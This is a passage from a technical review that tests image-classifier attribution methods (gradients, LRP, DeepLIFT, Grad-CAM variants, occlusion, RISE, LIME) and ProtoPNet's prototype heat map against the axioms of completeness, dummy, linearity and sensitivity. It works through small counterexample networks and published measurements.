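Sarpong and Commey write that this method is complete only if the network is linear. That condition is too strict. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove completeness for every ReLU network without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. In such a network, doubling all the pixel values doubles the output, and in general F(kx) = kF(x) for any positive k. Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives

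x₁ ∂F/∂x₁ + x₂ ∂F/∂x₂ + … = F(x)

A black image produces an output of zero, so attributions that add up to the output satisfy completeness with a black baseline. For example, for the function max(x₁, x₂), which equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), inputs of 3 and 1 get attributions of 3 and 0, which add up to the output of 3.

Most practical networks have biases. The saturated network has two, both equal to 1, and gradient times input gives its input an attribution of 2 × 0 = 0. The method attributes too much when a function multiplies its inputs. For x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1, each input gets an attribution of 1, so the attributions add up to twice the output.

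Srinivas and Fleuret repair the sum by giving credit to the biases as well:

F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂F/∂bⱼ

If we write the saturated network as a − ReLU(b − x) with a = b = 1, the input x gets an attribution of 0, a gets 1 and b gets 0. The attributions now sum to the output, but all the credit goes to a constant inside the network, so they don't show which pixels mattered.

They also prove that no map with one number per pixel can have two attractive properties at once, completeness and local dependence. They define completeness loosely, requiring only that the output can be recovered from the map and the input. Local dependence requires the map to stay the same throughout each of the many small regions of possible images where a ReLU network is linear. The two conflict because a linear function of D pixels has D weights and one constant, and a map of D numbers is too small to also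 encode the constant.

To show that complete methods can mislead, Srinivas and Fleuret use a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At (2, 2), the output responds three times as strongly to x₁ as to x₂, yet Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero attributes 4 to each input. At (1.5, 1.5), it attributes 2.5 to x₁ and 3.5 to x₂.

They call these attributions counter-intuitive, but the example is less damaging than it looks. The function

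x₁ + 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1)

agrees with theirs in both regions, and it is simply a term for x₁ plus a term for x₂. At (2, 2) each term is worth 4, so any method that divides the output fairly should return 4 and 4. The local slopes answer a different question, namely what a small change would do now. Neither answer is wrong, and a user has to decide which question to ask.

Srinivas and Fleuret turn their decomposition into a map for display, called FullGrad. They take absolute values, rescale each layer's maps to run from 0 to 1, enlarge them and add them up. Sarpong and Commey say FullGrad satisfies all four axioms, but the displayed map satisfies none of them. The absolute values and the rescaling violate completeness and linearity. The output layer's bias has no position in the image, so the map of the saturated network is blank, which violates sensitivity. The map also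 violates dummy because FullGrad draws a filter's bias at the filter's centre. If the filter uses only the pixel to the left of its centre, the central pixel gets credit although the network ignores it.

### Altering the backward pass

Backpropagation computes gradients by working back from the output through the layers. At each ReLU, it passes the signal back only if the ReLU's input was positive. Deconvolution instead passes the signal only if the backward signal itself is positive, and guided backpropagation requires both conditions. The resulting pictures are cleaner than raw gradients, but they don't show the gradient of anything the network computes.

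The saturated network subtracts its ReLU from 1, so the signal passed back to the ReLU is −1. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both set this signal to zero because it is negative, whatever the input. At x = 0.5, before saturation, the output has risen from 0 to 0.5 and the true gradient is 1, but both methods return 0, which breaks sensitivity and completeness.

The two altered methods also fail the dummy axiom. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two separate units, so its output is always 0. For a positive x, the ordinary gradients of 1 and −1 cancel, but the altered methods keep the 1 and discard the −1, so x gets an attribution of 1 for an output it can't affect. They fail linearity for the same reason, since they give x an attribution of 1 for ReLU(x) but 0 for −ReLU(x). Sarpong and Commey likewise say that both methods fail all four axioms. They also cite experiments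 by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who found that guided backpropagation's maps look much the same after random numbers replace the network's weights.

### Conserving a total: LRP and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, distributes the output itself. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to F(x), and each layer hands its relevance down to the layer below. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at each step:

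Σᵢ Rᵢ (lower layer) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (upper layer)

The pixels' relevances then add up to F(x). In the basic version, a unit j divides its relevance in proportion to what each lower unit i contributed to it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between the two units, and k runs over all the lower units. If a unit with relevance 10 has inputs of 3 and 1 with weights 1 and 2, the contributions are 3 and 2, so the inputs get relevance 6 and 4.

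Sarpong and Commey infer completeness from conservation, but this requires two further conditions. First, the baseline's output must be zero, because LRP distributes F(x), whereas completeness concerns F(x) − F(x′). Second, no relevance can be lost before it reaches the input. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator of each share is close to zero and the shares become huge, so a common variant adds a small constant ε to the denominator. The shares then add up to less than 1. If the contributions total 1 and ε is 0.25, only 80% of the relevance reaches the layer below. Biases can also absorb relevance. In the saturated network at x = 2, the output of 1 consists of a bias of 1 and a hidden unit at 0, so the bias receives all the relevance, the input receives none, and sensitivity fails.

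Another variant, the γ-rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions. Consider

F = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

with both inputs equal to 1. The first two units cancel, so the output depends only on x₂. The contributions to the output are 1, −1 and 1, and the basic rule correctly gives x₁ a total of 0 and x₂ a total of 1. With γ = 1, the positive contributions count double. The shares become 2/3, −1/3 and 2/3, so x₁ gets 1/3 and x₂ gets 2/3. This breaks dummy. It also breaks linearity, because explaining the three terms separately and adding up the results gives 0 and 1.

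Deleting the two cancelling units would leave the network's function unchanged, but LRP's attributions would change to 0 and 1. They therefore depend on how the network is implemented, which violates implementation invariance. Sarpong and Commey note that in ReLU networks without biases, LRP with the ε-rule reduces to gradient times input, which doesn't have this defect.

DeepLIFT handles saturation by comparing each unit's activation on the photograph with its activation on a baseline. Under its Rescale rule, the slope of a ReLU is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In the saturated network, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the slope is 1/2. The input x therefore gets 2 × (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1, exactly the change in output. DeepLIFT is complete by construction and gives zero to any pixel that hasn't changed from the baseline,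 so it also satisfies sensitivity.

Its weakness is implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that the chain rule, which makes ordinary gradients independent of the implementation, fails for these finite slopes. The inequality they print to show this is actually an equality, because the change in the intermediate quantity cancels. But their conclusion is right for networks in which several inputs meet. The two networks

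ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

have the same output for every input. With inputs 3 and 1 and a baseline of zero, the output rises from 0 to 1. In the first network, the input of the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, so its slope is 1/2 and the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In the second, the input of the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, its slope is 1, and the attributions are 2 and −1. Sarpong and Commey call the Rescale rule implementation-invariant in one table and only conditionally so in another. Both networks here use the Rescale rule, so the first table is wrong.

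Linearity and dummy together imply implementation invariance, though it isn't one of the four axioms in this comparison. Subtracting one of two equivalent networks from the other gives a network whose output is always zero. No pixel affects that output, so dummy requires every attribution to be zero, and linearity then requires the two original networks to have equal attributions. For the pair above, DeepLIFT gives the difference network attributions of −0.5 and 0.5. DeepLIFT satisfies linearity, so it must break dummy, although Sarpong and Commey credit it with both.

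### Class activation maps

Class activation maps start from a late convolutional layer and are the closest relatives of ProtoPNet's heat map. Each entry of the vectors in that layer forms a coarse grid, called a feature map. If Aᵏ(u) is the value of the k-th feature map at position u, nearly all of these methods compute

M(u) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ(u) )

and then enlarge M to the size of the image. They differ in the weights αₖ.

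Grad-CAM sets the weight αₖ to the average gradient of the class score over all positions of the k-th feature map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) presents the method as a generalisation of CAM, an older technique for networks that average each feature map before a final linear layer. Averaging the gradient loses nothing in those networks, because it is the same at every position, but in other networks it discards information about which positions affect the class score.

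Suppose a single feature map has two positions, both equal to 2, and the classifier uses only the upper one. The gradients are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM gives both positions a value of 1. If the classifier instead subtracts the lower position from the upper one, the average gradient is 0 and the map is blank regardless of the score.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the first of these errors in a realistic network. They modified VGG-16, a standard image classifier, by permanently setting to zero the weights connecting its first dense layer to the bottom 9 of 14 rows of the last feature maps. They traced the receptive fields back to the image and found that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the area, had no influence on the output. The network still learned to classify photographs well, with the correct class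 among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for an unmasked version.

They then made two sets of 100 images, one from strips of real photographs and the other with an image generator. Each image had one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the dead zone. For each attribution map, they took the square root of the sum of squared values in the dead zone and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. Dummy requires a score of 0%, because pixels in the dead zone cannot affect the prediction. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49%. Grad-CAM violated the axiom on both sets, scoring 22.7% on the first and 21.6% on the second. The score is a ratio of square roots, so 22.7% means that a modest share of the map's squared intensity, about 5%, lay in the dead zone.

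Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the effect doesn't depend on what a network has learned. In a small network with random weights, more than 20 filters and no access to the lower half of the feature maps, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't black. The weighted sum of feature maps is as likely to be negative as positive, but the final ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average is above zero.

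Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, had earlier chosen the weights with two axioms in mind, conservation and sensitivity. Conservation requires the values of M, before the final ReLU and the enlargement, to add up to the class score. Sensitivity requires the total credit for each feature map to equal the drop in score when that feature map is set to zero. This is much stronger than the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, and it applies to feature maps instead of pixels. In general the two requirements conflict. For example, if the score is the product of two feature maps, setting either one to zero removes the whole score, so the credits required by sensitivity add up to twice the score.

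Fu and colleagues therefore looked for weights that come close to satisfying both. Their method, XGrad-CAM, averages the gradients, giving more weight to positions where the feature map is more active. The sum of M then equals the class score apart from a term due to biases. They found this term to be small in the last convolutional layers of five networks and large in earlier layers.

The next table combines their VGG-16 measurements with the dead-zone scores that Taimeskhanov and colleagues obtained on the composite photographs. The first two columns give average relative errors, so 0 is perfect.

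| Method | Error in feature-map sensitivity (Fu and colleagues) | Error in conservation (Fu and colleagues) | Dead-zone score (Taimeskhanov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 | 22.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 1 | far above 1 | 28.8% |
| Ablation-CAM | 0 | 0.145 | 21.0% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 | 23.8% |
| Score-CAM | – | – | 19.9% |
| HiResCAM | – | – | 0.0% |

Ablation-CAM has no error in the first column because Fu and colleagues derive its weights from the same drops in score that their axiom refers to. XGrad-CAM reduces Grad-CAM's conservation error by five sixths but highlights the dead zone just as much as Grad-CAM does. Better weights can correct the total without assigning credit to the right places, because every method in the table except HiResCAM applies a single weight to a whole feature map. Fu and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM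 and XGrad-CAM are identical at the last convolutional layer of networks that average their feature maps before a linear layer, such as ResNet-101, so the results in the first two columns don't generalize to all image classifiers.

The errors also didn't predict how the methods performed in a masking test. When Fu and colleagues covered the regions with the top 20% of values in each map, VGG-16's confidence fell by 49.4% for Grad-CAM++, 49.1% for XGrad-CAM and 46.9% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ did best in this test, although it violated the axioms most. But it did badly on photographs with two kinds of object. When five people tried to name the highlighted class from pictures based on its maps, they were right about 31% of the time, compared with about 70% for the other three methods.

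HiResCAM multiplies the gradient and the activation at each position without averaging, so it gives 2 and 0 in the first two-position example. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that its map of the masked network is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although the dead zone covers only 24%. Pixels between the two boundaries can affect the output through receptive fields that reach upwards, yet HiResCAM always gives them zero. This violates sensitivity, because if changing one of these pixels alters a photograph's score, the photograph and its altered copy can serve as the input and the baseline.

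Score-CAM uses no gradients. It enlarges each feature map into a soft mask, multiplies the image by the mask, and runs the network on the result. A softmax then turns the changes in score into positive weights that always add up to 1. Doubling the network's score therefore doesn't double the map, and neither linearity nor completeness can hold.

All of these methods fail on the saturated network, whatever weights they use, because its only feature map, ReLU(1 − x), is zero at x = 2 and stays zero when multiplied by any weight. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless say that HiResCAM and Score-CAM satisfy sensitivity. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) also argues that gradient-based weights underestimate how strongly the output depends on the features, and replaces Grad-CAM's gradients with terms based on Integrated Gradients.

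The last two steps of the recipe also break axioms. The final ReLU removes evidence against a class. If the score is −x, raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the score by 1, but the map shows 0, which breaks sensitivity. Explaining the negative of the score gives 1, where linearity requires 0. Enlarging a 14 by 14 grid to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies the sum of its values by roughly 256, so a grid that satisfied completeness no longer does. The enlargement also gives credit to every pixel underneath a bright position, which breaks the dummy axiom if the encoder ignores any of those pixels. ProtoPNet's heat map uses neither averaged gradients nor a final ReLU, but it is enlarged in the same way.

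Wolf and colleagues claim that activation-based methods break sensitivity or completeness, citing Fu and colleagues. The claim is correct, but the measurements support only part of it. They show that the totals are wrong at one layer, but the sensitivity error is for removing whole feature maps, so it is weak evidence about single pixels. The small counterexamples are better evidence that these methods break sensitivity at the pixel level.

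### Removing parts of the image

Perturbation methods change the image and watch the output. Occlusion, the simplest, replaces one pixel or patch at a time with a baseline value and records the drop:

φᵢ = F(x) − F(x with part i replaced)

Occlusion can violate completeness because it measures only what an input adds when all the others are already present. For the product x₁x₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, removing either input reduces the output from 1 to 0. Since the product needs both inputs, each gets full credit, and the attributions add up to 2. For max(x₁, x₂) with the same values, removing either input changes nothing because the other can replace it, so both get 0 although the output is 1. The Shapley value also counts what an input adds when it comes before the others, and it gives each input 1/2 in both examples.

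The second case matters for prototypes because two parts of a photograph can match a prototype equally well. Covering either one then leaves the similarity score unchanged, so occlusion assigns no importance to either.

Occlusion of single pixels satisfies the other three axioms. Dummy holds because replacing a pixel that never affects the output causes no drop. Linearity holds because the drops for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sums of their drops. Sensitivity holds because, if only one pixel differs from the baseline, replacing it produces the baseline's output, so the drop is nonzero whenever the two outputs differ. With larger patches, dummy fails because an unused pixel receives credit for its neighbours' effect.

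RISE scores an image many times, each time covering a random set of pixels. With enough masks, pixel i's value approaches the average score over the masks that leave it visible. Suppose a model's score is x₁x₂, with both pixels equal to 1, and it ignores a third pixel. If each pixel is independently visible half the time, pixels 1 and 2 get 0.5 each, because the score is 1 only when both are visible. The unused pixel gets 0.25, the average score over all masks, so RISE violates dummy whenever that average isn't zero. It also violates completeness here, because the values add up to 1.25 instead of 1.

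RISE also violates sensitivity. For F = 1 − x with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, the output is 0 whenever the pixel is visible, so RISE gives the pixel an attribution of 0, even though the pixel changes the output from 1 to 0. Sarpong and Commey state without qualification that RISE satisfies sensitivity.

LIME also runs the network on masked images, then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which parts are visible, and uses the coefficients as attributions. It usually gives more weight to masks that hide little, to describe the network's behaviour near the actual image. If the masks of the two-input product that keep two, one and no inputs have weights of 4, 2 and 1, both coefficients are 2/3 and their sum is 4/3. As the weight of the mask that keeps no inputs shrinks towards zero, each coefficient approaches 1, the value occlusion gives, so making LIME more local makes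 the double counting worse.

The weights can also violate the dummy axiom. With an unused third input and weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 for masks that keep three, two, one and no inputs, the unused input gets about −0.04 instead of zero. KernelSHAP uses a particular set of weights that avoids both problems, and its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if it includes every possible mask. Many versions of LIME also add a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero, which can make them violate linearity and sensitivity.

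### The methods against the four axioms

The verdicts below apply to the map the user sees, after any absolute values, final ReLU and enlargement are applied. This choice explains part of the disagreement with Sarpong and Commey. For example, Grad-CAM without its final ReLU is linear in the class score for a given layer. "Depends" means that the verdict varies with the network, the propagation rule or the weighting of masks, as described above.

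| Method | Completeness | Dummy | Linearity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, signed | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient, absolute value | No | Yes | No | No |
| SmoothGrad, signed | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| SmoothGrad, absolute value | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gradient times input | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| FullGrad | No | No | No | No |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution | No | No | No | No |
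| LRP | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM, HiResCAM, Score-CAM | No | No | No | No |
| Occlusion, single pixels | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion, patches | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| RISE | No | No | Yes | No |
| LIME | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Integrated Gradients, Shapley values with a baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

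## Does the ProtoPNet heat map satisfy the four axioms?

Wolf and colleagues conclude that ProtoPNet breaks all four axioms. They attribute the failures of dummy, completeness and sensitivity to the heat map, and the failure of linearity to the logarithm in the similarity formula. A network with nine pixels is enough to prove that they are right about dummy and completeness. Whether sensitivity fails depends on the version of the heat map, and linearity holds for the map that Chen and colleagues draw. The heat map also breaks implementation invariance, an axiom that Wolf and colleagues list but don't apply to ProtoPNet.

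Below, "logarithmic map" refers to the heat map of Chen and colleagues, and "flipped-distance map" refers to the one Wolf and colleagues compute by subtracting each squared distance from the largest possible squared distance.

### A network that moves one pixel

The heat map can be right only if each latent position lies over the pixels that determine its value. But *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* points out that enlarging the map places every latent position by the same scaling rule, regardless of how the network's layers have transformed the image.

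Wolf and colleagues test this assumption with a greyscale image of 3 by 3 pixels and two convolutional layers. Each layer has a single 3 by 3 grid of weights, in which the top-left weight is 1 and the other eight are 0. A border of zeros surrounds each layer's input so that the grid can also be centred on pixels at the edge.

At every stop, the first layer copies the value diagonally above and to the left of the window's centre. This moves the whole image one step down and to the right, and the last row and column drop out. If x₁₁ is the top-left pixel, the rows of the output are

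(0, 0, 0), (0, x₁₁, x₁₂), (0, x₂₁, x₂₂)

The second layer does the same but moves its window two steps at a time, so it stops only at the four corners of this grid. At three of them, the top-left cell of the window lies in the border of zeros. At the bottom-right corner it lies on the centre of the grid, which holds x₁₁. The rows of the latent feature map are therefore

(0, 0), (0, x₁₁)

The bottom-right latent value is a copy of the top-left pixel. The other eight pixels never affect anything, so they are dummies.

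Wolf and colleagues enlarge this grid and stop there. Adding a prototype turns the example into a complete test. Let the prototype be the number 1, let the top-left pixel be white (1) and all the others black (0), and let the baseline be an all-black image. The squared distances are 1 at three latent positions and 0 at the bottom right. The largest possible distance is 1 if all values lie between 0 and 1, so the flipped distances are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Linear interpolation with the corners of the two grids aligned gives the heat map

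(0, 0, 0), (0, 0.25, 0.5), (0, 0.5, 1)

The similarity score, measured as a flipped distance, is 1 for the image and 0 for the baseline. Whatever order the pixels are added in, the top-left pixel raises the score by 1 and the others don't change it, so its Shapley value is 1 and theirs are 0. The heat map gives 0 to the top-left pixel and positive values to four pixels that don't affect the score.

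In this example, the heat map violates three axioms. It violates dummy because it gives credit to pixels that don't affect the score. It violates completeness because its values add up to 2.25, although the score rose by only 1. It violates sensitivity because the image and the baseline differ in only one pixel and have different scores, yet that pixel gets 0. Wolf and colleagues use the example only to show that dummy fails, but it is a better argument about sensitivity than the one they give.

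The example leaves out the two 1×1 layers that follow the encoder in a ProtoPNet, but it also works with them. These layers can pass a value through unchanged, and the clipping function that Wolf and colleagues put at the end leaves 0 and 1 as they are. Chen and colleagues use a sigmoid there, which turns 0 and 1 into 0.5 and 0.73. With a prototype of 0.73, the numbers in the map change, but the bottom-right position still matches best and the dummies still get credit.

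The example also shows how ProtoPNet's two pictures can match and both be wrong. Suppose the prototype came from a training image identical to the test image. The software would crop both images around the point where the heat map is brightest, which is the black pixel at the bottom right. A viewer would see two identical black squares and have no reason to doubt them, but the prototype match came from a white pixel in the opposite corner.

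### What one small network can prove

This example proves that the ProtoPNet heat map is not guaranteed to satisfy the dummy axiom, and no experiment on trained networks could change that. But it does not show how often, or by how much, the maps of trained networks violate the axiom.

Its weights are extreme because every layer pushes the image in the same direction. A trained layer usually has weights on all sides of the centre, and their displacements probably cancel to a large extent. The size of the window also limits the displacement. VGG-16 has thirteen three-by-three layers, spread over five levels of resolution. If each of them moved its input one step to the right, a feature would end up 90 pixels from where it started. That is nearly three latent positions out of seven, enough to move a match from a bird's head to its tail, but it requires all thirteen layers to shift their input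 the same way.

Wolf and colleagues motivate the example by saying that in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet the receptive field of each latent position is the whole image. This overstates the receptive field for VGG-19, and even more so for VGG-16, for which *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* lists a mean of 52.5% of the image. The counterexample still works whenever a receptive field extends well beyond the block of pixels under the latent position.

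Large receptive fields make the dummy axiom harder to violate. If every pixel can affect some latent position and no weight is exactly zero, the network has no dummies and the axiom holds trivially. For example, if we change the zero weights in the nine-pixel network to 0.001, the eight pixels affect the score very slightly and are no longer dummies. The heat map hardly changes and is just as misleading, but it no longer violates the axiom. A violation of dummy in an idealised network is therefore evidence of a more general fault, which is that a pixel's brightness need not reflect its influence.

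Showing that the dummy axiom fails in a realistic network requires building dummy inputs into it, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did for class activation maps with their dead zone. Their experiment doesn't carry over directly to ProtoPNet, because their classifier did not use some latent positions at all, whereas ProtoPNet takes its maximum over all of them.

Wolf and colleagues sometimes claim more than their proof supports. After looking at maps from trained networks, they write that the features in a prototype are "just mapped to an arbitrary position in latent space". The proof shows only that this can happen. Their supplement reports that one network, trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, had learned local features, since most of the image had little effect on its Shapley values. But ProtoPNet's heat maps for that network still lay mostly in the background, so local features don't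 guarantee a correctly placed map. The same is true of the nine-pixel network, where the feature is as local as possible but the map is in the wrong corner.

Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, say more cautiously that the spatial relationship between image and latent space cannot be guaranteed when the encoder is a deep convolutional network. They extend the claim to PIP-Net, ProtoTree, XProtoNet and Deformable ProtoPNet. Xu-Darme and colleagues, among others, have set out to measure how large the errors are in practice.

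### Positions that lose

Wolf and colleagues give another argument that the heat map violates the dummy axiom. ProtoPNet passes on the distance from only one latent position, but the heat map also shows values at all the others. They conclude that the map gives credit to features that have no effect.

*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) makes the same argument but calls the axiom sensitivity, which it defines to include dummy. It argues that earlier prototype networks break this axiom because they take a maximum, so some highlighted areas may contribute nothing to the prediction.

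This fairly describes what happens on a particular image. In the earlier example, pixels that affect only the top-right position contributed nothing to the warbler prototype's score, although the heat map shows that position's similarity.

They are not dummies, though, because they can change the score of other images. If the top-right part of the photograph showed a better match, with a distance below 0.1, it would determine the score. Pixel x₃ in the earlier four-pixel example is a similar case. Its route loses, but Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, which both satisfy dummy, still give it credit. Crediting a losing position therefore doesn't show that the heat map violates dummy.

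The argument would succeed for a position that cannot win on any image. Whether a network has such a position depends on its weights, and neither paper shows that one exists. Removing the losing positions from the map would not help either. ProtoTree sets them to zero before enlarging the map, but in the nine-pixel network their flipped distances are already zero, and the map still gives all its credit to dummies.

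The losing positions can still mislead viewers into thinking that a moderately bright area of the warbler photograph contributed moderately to the score. That inference is wrong, even though the map can show such an area without violating any of the listed axioms.

### The sum is wrong, but easy to correct

Wolf and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the completeness axiom. The score is the distance at one position, so the values of all pixels cannot be expected to add up to it.

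The sum is too large for two reasons. First, the map includes the losing positions. In the worked case, the four similarities add up to 3.601, while the score is 2.397. Second, enlarging the map repeats each value over many pixels. Stretching the same 2 by 2 grid to 4 by 4 pixels raises the sum to 14.40, about six times the score. In the nine-pixel network, the losing positions are zero in the flipped-distance map, so all of the excess comes from the enlargement.

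The table gives both versions of the map for that network, with ε = 0.0001. It also includes a rescaled map, the flipped-distance map divided by 2.25.

| Pixel | Flipped-distance map | Logarithmic map | Rescaled map | Shapley value (flipped distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left, the only one used | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 1 |
| Centre | 0.25 | 2.822 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Middle right and bottom middle, each | 0.5 | 4.952 | 0.222 | 0 |
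| Bottom right | 1 | 9.210 | 0.444 | 0 |
| The other four, each | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.25 | 25.401 | 1 | 1 |
| Rise in the score | 1 | 8.517 | 1 | 1 |

The rescaled map sums to exactly the rise in the score, so it is complete. Any map with a nonzero sum can be made complete by rescaling. But this map still assigns zero to the pixel that caused the entire rise and divides the rise among the dummy pixels, so completeness alone is very weak evidence that a map is right.

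The rescaled map also still fails sensitivity, because pixels that are the same in the image and the baseline get all the credit.

Rescaling also has an odd effect when a photograph matches a prototype less well than the black baseline image does. The photograph's score is then below the baseline's, so a complete map must have a negative sum, and rescaling multiplies every value by a negative number. The area with the best match gets the most negative value, as if it had lowered the score the most.

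Completeness compares an image's score with a baseline's, and ProtoPNet's map doesn't use a baseline. In the nine-pixel network, the attributions must add up to 1 if the baseline is black. If the baseline already has a white pixel in the top-left corner, they must add up to 0, because the two scores are equal. A map that stays the same for every baseline can't do both, so it must fail completeness. A defender of ProtoPNet could reply that the map was never meant to divide up a difference in scores. That reply has some force, since Chen and colleagues present the map as showing where the image resembles a prototype. But it doesn't answer the dummy objection, because a map that marks the wrong place is wrong with or without a baseline.

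### Sensitivity and the 95th percentile

Wolf and colleagues argue that the heat map violates sensitivity because cutting it off at the 95th percentile suppresses features with a nonzero attribution. They add that the choice of percentile is only a heuristic.

The percentile applies only to the crop, and the full heat map keeps its values below the threshold. The argument also rests on a slight misreading of the axiom. Sensitivity concerns a pixel that changes the network's output, and it doesn't forbid discarding part of an attribution map.

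One can still treat the crop itself as an explanation, with a value of 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside. The argument then works, and it is stronger than Wolf and colleagues make it. For any photograph, if changing a single pixel outside the rectangle changes the similarity score, the altered copy can serve as the baseline. The two images then differ only in that pixel and have different scores, yet the pixel has an attribution of 0. Such a pixel should be very easy to find when receptive fields cover most of the image.

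*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* turns this idea into a quantity. It marks the pixels above the 90th percentile of the enlarged map and defines the misalignment as

Δ = max ‖ s(x) − s(x̄) ‖

where s is the similarity map and the maximum runs over all images x̄ that differ from x only outside the marked pixels. A misalignment of zero means that nothing outside the highlighted area can alter the similarities. Sensitivity gives only a yes or a no, but Δ grows with the influence of the hidden pixels, so it separates a tiny leak from a serious one.

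The full heat map fails in its flipped-distance version, as the nine-pixel network shows. The logarithmic version passes that test because it gives the top-left pixel 0.693 instead of 0. It would pass with any network that uses linear interpolation. The similarity log((d + 1)/(d + ε)) is positive at every distance, and linear interpolation only averages these values, so no pixel can get exactly zero. If the latent vectors hold 128 numbers between 0 and 1, the squared distance is at most 128 and the similarity never falls below about 0.008.

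That the logarithmic map satisfies sensitivity means little, because a map that gave every pixel the same positive number would satisfy it too. Because the logarithmic map is positive everywhere, it also violates dummy for every network that has a dummy pixel. In the nine-pixel network, it credits all eight dummies, while the flipped-distance map credits four. If the software rescales the logarithmic map to run from 0 to 1 before colouring it, the result is the flipped-distance map again, with a zero for the pixel that matters.

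Cubic interpolation gives different values because it can overshoot. With the version in the widely used OpenCV library, the top-left pixel of the flipped-distance map gets about 0.008 instead of 0, and the bottom-right pixel gets 1.18. Strictly speaking, the map then satisfies sensitivity in this example, but the axiom is a crude test of a picture in which 0 and 0.008 both look black. The map would still fail on a larger grid, because cubic interpolation uses only four cells along each axis. In a 7 by 7 grid, a bright cell in one corner adds nothing to the pixels in the opposite corner.

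### Does the logarithm break linearity?

Wolf and colleagues object that the heat map shows distances, while the network applies a logarithm to those distances before computing the class scores. They conclude that the heat map does not satisfy linearity, and they remove the logarithm from the network.

The objection depends on the map showing distances, and such a map does not match the prototypes' contributions to the score. In the worked case, the two warbler prototypes had smallest distances of 0.1 and 0.5. If the largest possible distance is 4, their flipped-distance maps peak at 3.9 and 3.5, so the prototypes look almost equally important. But the first contributes more than twice as much to the warbler's score as the second (2.397 versus 1.098).

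But the map that Chen and colleagues draw shows the logarithmic similarities. The last layer multiplies the peak of each similarity map by a weight and adds up the results, so there is no non-linear step between that peak and the classifier's sum. Replacing the flipped-distance map with the original one removes the mismatch without changing the network.

The linearity axiom constrains the attributions of weighted sums of models and doesn't require the models to be linear. Each similarity score is a highly non-linear function of the pixels, with or without the logarithm. Shapley values of the logarithmic scores would satisfy linearity, just as Shapley values of the distances would.

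Whether the heat map satisfies linearity depends partly on how we define a class map, since ProtoPNet draws a map for each prototype but not for each class. The natural definition is the sum of the prototype maps weighted by the last layer, which satisfies linearity by construction. Interpolation preserves linearity, because enlarging a weighted sum of grids gives the same result as taking the weighted sum of the enlarged grids. We can't test the axiom beyond such sums, because the method doesn't assign a map to an arbitrary function of the image.

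A smaller problem affects the explanation in terms of prototypes, which Wolf and colleagues regard as faithful once the logarithm is removed. The products of weight and similarity add up to the class score, but completeness requires them to add up to the difference between that score and the baseline's class score. In the nine-pixel network, a black image has a logarithmic similarity of 0.693. The products are complete only relative to an input with zero similarity to every prototype, which no image can have because the logarithmic similarity is always positive. Subtracting the baseline's similarity from each similarity score would solve the problem.

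### Moving the map without changing the network's answers

The most general argument against the heat map is that ProtoPNet scores each prototype by the maximum similarity over a grid of latent positions, and rearranging a grid doesn't change its maximum. Suppose we add a step after the encoder that shuffles the latent vectors among the positions in some fixed way, without altering the vectors themselves. Each prototype's best match is still the same vector at the same distance, so all similarity scores and class scores are unchanged for every image. But the heat map changes, because the software draws each value at its new position.

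*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* similarly remarks that even transposing the latent grid, which swaps its rows and columns, destroys its spatial correspondence with the image. Shuffling breaks implementation invariance, because the original and shuffled networks agree on every input but get different attributions.

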